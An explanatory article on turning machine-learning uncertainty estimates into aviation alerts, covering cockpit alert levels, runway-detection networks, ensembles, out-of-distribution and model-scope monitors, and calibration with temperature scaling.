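# Turning machine-learning uncertainty estimates into operator alerts in aviation

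## Cockpit alerts and what a learned model can report

Machine-learning models, which engineers fit to many examples instead of programming rule by rule, have begun to reach aircraft. They find runways in camera images, detect other traffic, or predict that a part is about to fail. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on such products for the cockpit, a few of which were already on sale. These models can usually output a number for how uncertain an answer is, along with the answer itself. The raw number is of little use to pilots because they act on alerts. The conventions for those alerts developed around sensors that behave very differently from neural networks.

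### What an alert is for

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, is the American guidance on alerts for large aeroplanes. Under the circular, alerts should attract the crew's attention, inform them of a specific abnormal condition and, in newer systems, advise them what to do about it. The circular also calls for no alert when the crew does not need to know about a condition.

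The circular explains a certification rule that sorts alerts into three levels, by how soon the crew must notice and how soon they must act. A warning is for a condition that the crew must notice and act on immediately, such as the one behind a ground-proximity system's spoken "pull up". A caution also needs immediate notice, but the response can come a little later. A collision avoidance system's announcement of nearby traffic is a caution, even though its official name is "traffic advisory". An advisory is for a condition that the crew should be aware of and may have to deal with at some point, such as, on some airliners, the failure of one of a tank's two fuel pumps. Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, a page from an avionics manual, describes a display with red warnings at the top of the list and a triple chime, amber cautions below them with a single chime, and white advisories at the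 bottom.

At any level, an alerting function either raises an alert or stays silent, and the hazard is either there or it isn't.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No hazard** | Unnecessary alert: a *false alert* if a fault or error in the alerting system caused it, a *nuisance alert* if the system worked as designed | Correct silence |

A fire bell set off by a chafed wire is a false alert. A terrain warning on a normal approach into a valley airport, when the crew can see the ridge and the aircraft is well clear of it, is a nuisance alert. Both distract the crew, and the FAA warns that frequent unnecessary alerts also add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, until they may ignore a real alert.

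With learned models, the distinction between false and nuisance alerts is less clear. Suppose a model flags a runway image because its training images contained no runway with that kind of paint, but its answer is still correct. One could argue that the system failed or that it worked as designed, since no specification mentions the paint. The crew won't care which it was, but the engineer should, because a fault needs a repair, while a nuisance alert needs a different threshold.

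### A network that finds the runway

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during an approach. From a crop of the image 224 pixels on a side, it estimates the position of each of the four runway corners. A second program then uses the corners' known real-world coordinates to search for the aircraft position and orientation from which they would appear where the network placed them. They trained the network on about 10,000 runway images, and its average error on images held back from training was below one pixel. It runs 30 to 60 times a second on an ordinary laptop. They have tested this research system on a data set but not yet in flight, though industry wants systems that can do this job. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure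 Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a similar detector that uses a forward-facing colour camera to supply position during autonomous landing.

For each corner, the network also outputs two standard deviations, which estimate the uncertainty in its horizontal and vertical pixel coordinates. That makes eight uncertainty values per image, or 240 a second at the slower end of the network's speed range, and no pilot wants to see them.

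By contrast, engineers worked through the failure modes of the conventional radio navigation receiver before anyone flew with it, and it usually has a validity flag, an indicator that appears on the instrument when the signal is not good enough to use. One exception is the automatic direction finder, an old instrument whose needle points towards a radio beacon. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of its manual for pilots, it has no flag to warn of a bad bearing. The chapter does list what disturbs the bearing (lightning, static from precipitation, distant stations at night). Nearly all of these disturbances also corrupt the beacon's Morse identification, so the pilot keeps listening to the identification as a substitute for the flag.

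The runway network has neither a complete list of failure modes nor a validity flag. In one failure that Valentin and colleagues show, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, even though the camera and processor were working and the output had the same format as a correct one. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of possible causes, such as mislabelled corners, misidentified runway edges and misleading lighting, but nobody could list them all. The network's standard deviations are the closest thing it has to a validity flag, but they come out of the same training as the answer. Valentin and colleagues caution that a model may be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike the training set.

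Conventional sensors can also mislead. The same FAA manual tells pilots to disregard a navigation indication, however valid it looks, if a notice has declared the transmitter unusable. The difference is that someone on the ground knew about the problem and could warn pilots.

### Conditions, shifts and monitors

The underlying problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data that engineers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. A runway network could face a similar shift when snow covers the threshold markings or when the sun is low over wet asphalt. Rudner and Toner point out that a shift is fairly easy to manage if engineers foresee it. Engineers can collect pictures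 of snow, for example, but a shift that nobody foresaw is harder to handle.

Aviation developers try to foresee as much as possible by writing down an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which a learned component is designed. For the runway network, it might cover the angle and distance of the approach, the type of runway, the time of day and the visibility. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the ODD to guide the choice of training data and as the reference for monitoring data in operation. EASA keeps the ODD separate from the operating conditions of the whole system because those are too coarse for these uses. For example, an aircraft might be approved for "daylight", but the people who train the network need to know where the sun is.

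An operational design domain (ODD) helps only with the quantities it lists. A landing approach can stay within the limits on all of them and still produce an image unlike anything in the training set.

That leaves work for a runtime monitor, a function that checks a model's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and can reject them. An input check might test whether the approach angle is inside the ODD, or whether the picture is too dark. An output check might test whether any real view of this runway could produce the four corner positions the network predicted. The four outcomes in the table also apply to the monitor, with the "hazard" being a position error larger than the approach can tolerate. The most dangerous outcome is a miss, in which the error is too large but the system still counts as available. Navigation engineers call this hazardous misleading information, a term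 Bruvik and colleagues also use for the camera.

### Three messages that are easy to confuse

Designers must still turn a monitor's rejection into an alert, and it isn't obvious what that alert should tell the crew. A system with a learned model can have three quite different things to report.

Some cockpit alerts warn of a hazard outside the aircraft, such as terrain ahead or another aircraft on a converging course. The crew should respond by manoeuvring, often within seconds and without investigating first.

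A message that a learned model's output is uncertain applies to one answer, possibly from one of thirty images in that second. Conditions outside the aircraft need not have changed, so a manoeuvre would be the wrong response. If the uncertainty is gone in the next image, the crew should do nothing and preferably not be alerted at all. If it lasts, they should stop relying on the answer and compare it with another source. Satellite navigation already has a routine for this. Under the US Army aircraft manual *TM 1-1510-225-10*, the crew responds to a GPS integrity alert by comparing the GPS position with the inertial unit and ground beacons. If the GPS solution is unacceptable, they navigate by other means until its integrity returns. The manual also describes separate display indications for a receiver self-check that has found an inconsistency and one that can't run. When the self-check can't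 run, the crew has no evidence of an error but has lost the means of detecting one.

"The function is no longer available" is a message about equipment, and the crew should respond by switching to another source of guidance or, if they have none, breaking off the approach. In Bruvik and colleagues' scheme, the system computes a bound on its own position error and compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. When the bound exceeds the limit, the system counts as unavailable and the crew uses other instruments. Whether the loss of a system requires an alert depends on what other equipment is on board. Under the FAA's guidance, the pilot should be made aware when the only sensor fails but may not need to know when one of several does.

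The second message can turn into the third as the flight goes on. *Loss of Integrity*, another Garmin manual page, describes an "UNABLE RNP" message that appears when the estimated position error exceeds what the procedure allows, or when GPS integrity is insufficient on the way to the final approach fix, the point where the last descent begins. The crew has until that fix to resolve the problem. If the aircraft passes the fix with the condition still present, the system generates a message to abort the approach. The position may be no more uncertain than it was a minute earlier, but the crew has less time to deal with it.

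Mixing up the messages can lead the crew to act needlessly or miss a danger. If the system presents a passing doubt about the runway's position as a hazard warning, the crew may fly a needless missed approach close to the ground. If a traffic detector can no longer detect aircraft and its display stays empty, the crew may conclude that there is no traffic. With a bare number such as "confidence 0.62", the crew must work out which of the three messages it represents. EASA doesn't allow this for malfunctions that require a missed approach during landings in the poorest visibility (Category III). They must be announced so that pilots can act "promptly without further interpretation".

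Model uncertainty is easier to separate from hazard for runways than for traffic. A runway is not a hazard the pilot needs to be warned about, so low confidence in its position reflects only the model's uncertainty. Low confidence that a smudge in the image is another aircraft is also weak evidence of a hazard, so a designer has to decide whether to alert the pilot to the uncertainty or to the possible hazard.

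### From a number to an operator

Engineers turn a raw uncertainty number into something a person sees or hears in five steps. They calibrate the number so that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. They set a threshold at which it becomes a flag, and filter the flags over time so that one bad image does not set off a chime. They then rank the resulting alert against others that might be active and choose how to display it.

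An alert may go to a pilot on board, a remote pilot or an air traffic controller. On a clear day, a pilot on board can check a runway detector very well by looking out of the window. A remote pilot has to rely on information sent over a data link, which may arrive late, and if the aircraft's camera is in doubt, its picture may not be enough to check the detector. Air traffic controllers watch many aircraft at once and act by radio, so an alert has to reach them early enough for them to give an instruction and for a pilot to carry it out.

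Learned tools are also coming to air traffic control. Siff reports that the FAA plans to use AI there by 2028. EASA's guidance includes a worked example from Europe, a tool that calculates how far apart arriving aircraft should fly on final approach and marks the distance on the controller's screen. The warning, caution and advisory levels come from rules for the flight decks of large aeroplanes, so designers of controllers' screens and remote pilots' stations must decide how much of that scheme to adopt.

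## Confidence scores, ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution detectors

An engineer building an alert for the runway camera can choose from several uncertainty estimates, which measure different things. The network produces some of them along with its answer. Others come from comparing the answers of several networks, or from comparing the new image with the training images. None of them measures the error itself, because that would require knowing the runway's true position in the image, which is what the network is trying to estimate.

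### Numbers that come with the answer

The most familiar of these numbers is the confidence score. A classifier, a network that sorts images into classes, first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The largest $p_c$ is the confidence score, and the simplest monitor rejects any answer whose score is below a threshold. An object detector gives a similar score to each box it draws around a runway or another aircraft.

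The softmax divides all of the probability among the classes the engineers chose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a network whose only classes are cat and dog. The two probabilities must still add up to one, and the network can assign 0.99 to either class. Confidence scores also can't reveal that an object detector has missed the runway completely, because the detector draws no box and so produces no score.

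For a continuous quantity, such as a corner's pixel coordinate, a network can have two outputs, a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The training images come with the true coordinate $y$ but not with a true variance, so the variance has to be learned indirectly, through the loss (the penalty that training minimises). Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the usual choice, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Its value for one image, which training adds up over all of them, is

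$$\ell = \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

The fraction penalises errors, but less when the variance is high, and the logarithm penalises high variance. Suppose the network is off by 2 pixels. A standard deviation of 1 pixel gives a loss of 4, 2 pixels gives the minimum of about 2.4, and 4 pixels gives about 3.0. So the loss is lowest when the variance matches the squared error the network typically makes on images of that kind. The runway network outputs eight such standard deviations for each image.

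A network learns to predict the variance of its errors only for the kinds of image in its training set, so on other kinds it can predict a small variance and still be badly wrong. Milder changes in conditions can also make the predicted variance a poor match for the actual errors.

### What an ensemble adds

Engineers can also train several networks and measure how far their answers differ. An ensemble typically has five members with the same design and the same training data. They differ only in the random weights they start from, which lead training to a slightly different solution each time. If each of $M$ members outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the ensemble's answer is the average $\mu_*$ of the means, and its variance splits into two parts:

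$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} (\mu_i - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

Suppose five networks place a runway corner at horizontal pixels 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101, each with a variance of 1. The data noise is 1, the model uncertainty is 0.4, and the combined standard deviation is about 1.2 pixels. On another image, they place the corner at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, again with a variance of 1 each. The data noise is still 1, but the model uncertainty rises to 50 and the combined standard deviation to about 7 pixels.

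Data noise comes from the image or the labels, for example when haze blurs the corner, and more training data would not remove it. More data would reduce model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. A designer might want to treat the two differently, since haze often matters less as the aircraft gets closer, while a gap in the training data lasts for the whole approach. A model's estimate of data noise can include other errors, though. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the chipmaker's modelling software, points out that in simulated data with no randomness, the "noise" term absorbs whatever error the model can't fit.

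Ensembles take extra computing time because every member has to process every image. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network repeatedly, each time with a random set of its neurons switched off, and measuring the spread of the answers. But it needs 20 to 30 runs per image, so a network that handles 30 to 60 images a second would drop to between one and three unless the runs go in parallel.

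The more serious problem is that members can agree on a wrong answer. For a true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} (\mu_i - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} (\mu_i - \mu_*)^2 + (\mu_* - y)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The first term on the right is their spread, which the ensemble can compute. The last term is their shared error, which nobody can compute without knowing $y$. Because the members share a design, a set of training images and any mistakes in the labels, they can make the same errors. Suppose the runway edge is always the sharpest bright line in the training images. If a snowplough has left a sharp bank of snow ten metres outside the edge, all five networks could put the corner on the snowbank, with a spread near zero. Only a comparison with something outside the ensemble, such as the runway's known geometry, could expose the error.

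NVIDIA's guide makes the same point about unfamiliar inputs. The spread can stay narrow on an input unlike anything in the training data, because the calculation of the spread doesn't use that data. Engineers can build an ensemble with less compute by saving one network at several stages of a single training run, but this makes the problem worse. These members resemble each other more than separately trained ones do, so their spread is narrower even though their answers are no better.

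### Ensembles for conflict alerts

Air traffic researchers have used a more formal kind of ensemble on short-term conflict alert, the ground system that warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Bayesian model averaging draws many models at random, favouring those that explain the data $D$ well, and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta^{(i)}, D)$$

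Here $x$ describes the pair of aircraft, $y$ is "alert" or "no alert", and $\theta^{(i)}$ stands for the settings of the $i$-th model. In *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2010) used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about distances and speeds. Their program makes random changes to a tree, such as adding or removing a question, and accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new tree fits the data. They used 2,500 radar cycles from the UK's air traffic service, each with twelve measurements, and 984 of the cycles were labelled as alerts.

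The study measured confidence as the share of trees that gave the same answer. In one run, the averaged trees misclassified 14.3% of the test cases and were both confident and correct on 62.8%. On the remaining 23% or so, they were correct but too few trees agreed, so a monitor that rejected every answer without strong agreement would have rejected these correct answers too. The study also categorizes some outcomes as "confident but incorrect", which it attributes to noise and overlap between the two classes.

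Schetinin, Jakaite and Krzanowski (2018) later applied Bayesian averaging to flight data from Heathrow airport in *Bayesian learning of models for estimating uncertainty in alert systems*. They calculated the probability of an alert by extrapolating the aircraft's tracks to their closest point of approach. If the variance of the predicted probabilities exceeded a threshold, they marked the prediction as uncertain. Their models reproduced the alert system with 82.1% accuracy, and the predictions were significantly less uncertain than those from bootstrap aggregation, which trains each model on a random resample of the data. The accuracy figure measures agreement with the alert system, which itself makes errors, rather than with what the aircraft went on to do. Lower variance isn't an improvement in itself, because the predictions of models that share an error also have low variance.

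### Comparing an image with the training set

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes how unlike the training data an input looks and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The simplest version works on the image alone, before the network has processed it. It measures a few properties $s_j(x)$, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags the image if any of them falls outside the range $[a_j, b_j]$ that covers nearly all of the training images:

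$$\text{flag if } s_j(x) < a_j \ \text{ or } \ s_j(x) > b_j \ \text{ for any } j$$

A detector that checks brightness and the number of edges catches a camera feed that has become much too dark, but it won't catch a well-lit picture of a motorway if both values are normal.

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from the image. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features $f(x)$ with their mean $m$ over the training set, and uses their covariance matrix $S$ to measure the gap relative to how much the training features vary in each direction:

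$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-m)^{\top} S^{-1} (f(x)-m)}$$

For a classifier, engineers usually compute a separate mean for each class and measure how far an input's features are from the nearest one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such distances can fail because the features, which the network learned for another purpose, may not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and because the best way to measure distance depends on unfamiliar images that engineers don't have. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance works well on inputs far from the training data and less well on those close to it. The close ones are probably the greater worry for a landing system, because a runway with unusual markings still looks like a runway and is harder to reject than a picture of open sea.

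A third type of score, energy, uses the same logits as the softmax but keeps their overall size:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 10 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 5 and −5, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Their energies are about −10 and −5, and the higher energy marks the second input as less familiar. With only one class, such as "runway", the sum in the energy formula has a single term, so energy ranks the boxes just as the class logit does and adds no information. An unfamiliar image can also produce a strong response from the network, which gives it a low energy and makes it appear familiar.

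### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Familiar inputs don't guarantee that a network is right, and unfamiliar ones don't guarantee that it is wrong, although engineers who use OOD flags as a safety monitor assume a close connection. Guérin and colleagues showed this with a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.7% accuracy. When they brightened the photographs in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4% after the first step and 37.9% after the third. It isn't clear at which step the photographs should count as out of distribution, and any cutoff would leave some images that the network gets right beyond it and some that it gets wrong before it.

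They propose to judge monitors by the errors they catch. Their term for the set of inputs on which a particular network $f$ is correct is its model scope,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer. An ideal monitor would reject everything outside this set and nothing inside it.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one by using their knowledge of which test images came from the familiar set. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. The detector did best on sets showing objects from classes that the network didn't have, because every answer on those images was wrong. Even there, it caught less than 93% of all errors in the median case, because the rest were on familiar images. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many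 correct answers. These percentages depend on the mix of images in the test. If unfamiliar images are rarer in service, the detector will catch a smaller share of the errors, because more of them will be on familiar images.

Uncertainty scores can be unreliable as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors because they can be low for unfamiliar inputs and high for familiar ones. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and measured uncertainty with entropy ($-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when all the probability is on one class). The network's predictions had very low entropy for some of the clothing and high entropy for some ordinary digits.

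### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a runway detector and scored all of them by the errors they caught. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small and fast network that draws a box around the runway. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. The monitors ran in sequence:

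- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply, with the approach that the detector is designed for. The aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a path angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw.
- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (here a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags values at the extremes of the training set.
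- The model-scope monitor reads the detector's last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues grouped the values that this layer produced for correct detections in training and drew the smallest box around each group. The monitor rejects detections whose values fall outside all the boxes.

They excluded incorrect detections when fitting the boxes, following Guérin and colleagues, who had found that this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no real loss of precision.

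The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the ODD. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area that the two covered together. Any missed runway or spurious box made the whole image an error. With $m(x) = 1$ when the monitor rejects an image, the three metrics are shares of all $n$ images:

$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\}$$

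$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i) = 0\}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\}$$

Safety gain measures the errors that the monitor catches, residual hazard measures the errors it lets through, and availability cost measures the correct outputs it rejects. The last column of the table is calculated from these results and shows the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

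| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.196 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.199 |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.181 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.195 |
| ODD + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| OOD + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.180 |
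| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.177 |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an unflagged error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of the images, so about three in four rejections were unnecessary. Much of the improvement came from using fewer images. The monitors rejected 41% of them, and rejecting the same number at random would have reduced that share to about 12%. Of the images that passed all three monitors, 17.7% still had errors.

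The model-scope monitor was the best at picking out errors, which made up 38% of its rejections. Errors made up 22% of the ODD monitor's rejections and 21% of the OOD monitor's, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The ODD monitor still has a purpose, because engineers have no test evidence for approaches outside the design limits, even when the detector happens to be right on them. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

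They then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths. The recorded aircraft positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond. These are the results at the lowest and highest strengths:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | Model scope: residual hazard | Model scope: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, light | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.215 | 0.085 |
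| Brightness, heavy | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, light | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 |
| Defocus blur, heavy | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Fog, light | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Fog, heavy | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, light | 0.272 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 0.223 | 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, heavy | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.104 |
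| Gaussian noise, light | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, heavy | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

Under light Gaussian noise, a random grain over the whole image, the OOD monitor let no errors through because it rejected 99.8% of the images. In 67.9% of the images, it rejected a correct detector output. Under heavy noise that share fell to 18.4%, but only because the detector had few correct outputs left to reject. The monitor did the same thing in both cases, and whether that was sensible depended on how well the detector coped with the noise, which the monitor doesn't measure.

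Other corruptions hardly triggered the OOD monitor. At the middle strength of frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images and the OOD monitor missed 32.7%, although it rejected every image at the same strength of defocus blur. The model-scope monitor did badly on nearly all the corrupted sets. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it depends on the detector's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs.

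They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This argument is more convincing for a faulty camera than for fog. The design conditions exclude fog, so rejecting a foggy image is formally correct. But the detector was still right on 71% of the images in the heaviest fog, and a crew might well want its help in those conditions.

### Monitoring features that people can inspect

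A human reader cannot interpret the values in the model-scope monitor's boxes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor features that an engineer or certification reviewer could inspect. They point out that a network can fail to pick up the parts of the runway it needs even when the image is inside the ODD and the members of an ensemble agree.

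Their network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. An algorithm then searches for 512 recurring patterns in those numbers, called "atoms", such that a combination of at most eight atoms approximates any patch. Some atoms respond to threshold markings or the edges of the tarmac, and others to the texture of a particular simulator. Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms using the test images, which came from two simulators and two satellite maps. They classed an atom as content if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation of the corners.

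The monitor checks which atoms are active in an image and computes the probability that the network has what it needs:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{512} \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the monitor tends to reject images by default, and an active atom can raise an image's score but never lower it. Training reduced most of the weights to zero, leaving 34 atoms, 78% of them content atoms. Given one image with the runway in view and one without, the monitor scored the one with the runway higher 96% of the time.

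The test was easy because the bad examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture, so it shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway. A landing system also needs to detect when the runway is visible but the predicted corners are a few pixels off, since errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The content share doesn't track accuracy closely. A second network, trained from scratch, put about the same share of its weight on content atoms (80%) as the first, but its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels against 4.4. Valentin and colleagues add that the sorting depends on how varied the four image sources are. If all of them show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content.

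## How confidence becomes wrong when conditions change

Suppose a monitor rejects every answer with a confidence score below 0.9. If the detector is right on 90% of the images that get a score of 0.9, the engineer can work out how many errors will pass. If it is right on only 70% of them, three times as many errors pass with the same score.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out to be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same at every level of confidence:

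$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer, $y$ the right answer and $\hat{p}$ the confidence score.

Nobody can check this directly, because hardly any two images get exactly the same score. Engineers sort the answers into bins by score and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Here are invented results for a runway detector on 1,000 images:

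| Score | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of images in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

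For the table, that is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.055, so the confidence is off by 5.5 percentage points on average.

An average like this can hide gaps that matter for an alert. In the top bin, the scores predict a 3% error rate, but the actual rate is 8%. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would let through 48 errors instead of the 18 the engineer expected. The 9-point gap in the second bin is larger, but that bin has only 50 images, so chance could explain most of the gap.

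The uncertainty estimate for a corner's pixel coordinate is calibrated if the true position falls inside the predicted intervals as often as it should. If the errors are Gaussian, 68% should be within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within 1.96. Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel when the errors actually have a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Its 95% interval then contains the true position only about 67% of the time.

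Coverage can also be right overall when the individual standard deviations are wrong, for example if they are too wide on easy images and too narrow on hard ones. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, therefore add a second check to their work on runway corners. They sort the predictions into $B$ bins by predicted variance and compare the average predicted variance $\hat{v}_b$ with the average squared error $\hat{e}_b$ in each:

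$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\big|\sqrt{\hat{e}_b} - \sqrt{\hat{v}_b}\big|}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_b}}$$

An expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) of 0.1 means that the typical error differs from the predicted error by 10% on average.

### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of images and outputs a confidence of 0.95 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a monitor cannot use that score to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, because a threshold of 0.9 accepts every image and a threshold of 0.96 rejects every image. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point about expected calibration error (ECE) in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, noting that a model can bring it to zero by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input.

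This detector lacks sharpness. A classifier's scores are sharp when they are close to 0 or 1, and a position estimate is sharp when its standard deviation is small. Sharpness is useful only with calibration, because an overconfident network can also be sharp. Valentin and colleagues evaluated their runway network on both. An alert depends on the scores being low for images the network gets wrong, and a low ECE is not evidence that they are.

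### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores after training:

1. Engineers freeze the trained network and run it on labelled images that it did not train on.
2. They divide all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax: $p_c = e^{z_c/T} / \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$.
3. They choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the right answer. This penalises confident errors heavily.
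4. They keep that $T$ for every image in service.

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. For example, if a detector with two classes, runway and background, outputs logits of 4 and 0 for an image, its raw confidence is 0.98, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.88. The correction is exact if the detector is right on 88% of such images.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the largest logit, so the detector's accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the ranking of the images by confidence doesn't change either, so a threshold of 0.9 on the corrected score rejects the same images as a threshold of about 0.988 on the raw one. Scaling makes the threshold easier for the engineer to set, but it doesn't make the monitor better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

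The temperature correction relies on a relationship between the size of the logits and the error rate, and that relationship can change with the weather. Suppose that in fog the detector still outputs logits of 4 and 0 on some images but is right on only 65% of them. The correct temperature would be about 6.5, but the system still uses 2 and reports a confidence of 0.88. If $T$ were fitted on foggy images instead, clear images with the same logits would get a confidence of 0.65, although the detector is right on 88% of them. Night images could need a third value. A smear on the lens might hide the same runway corner throughout an approach, and the right temperature for that case can't be learned from clean images.

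### The studies of 2017 and 2019

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard method. They tested networks on six image datasets and four document datasets and found that ECE was typically between 4% and 10% before correction. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.53%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%. On the same photographs, a much older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.85% before correction.

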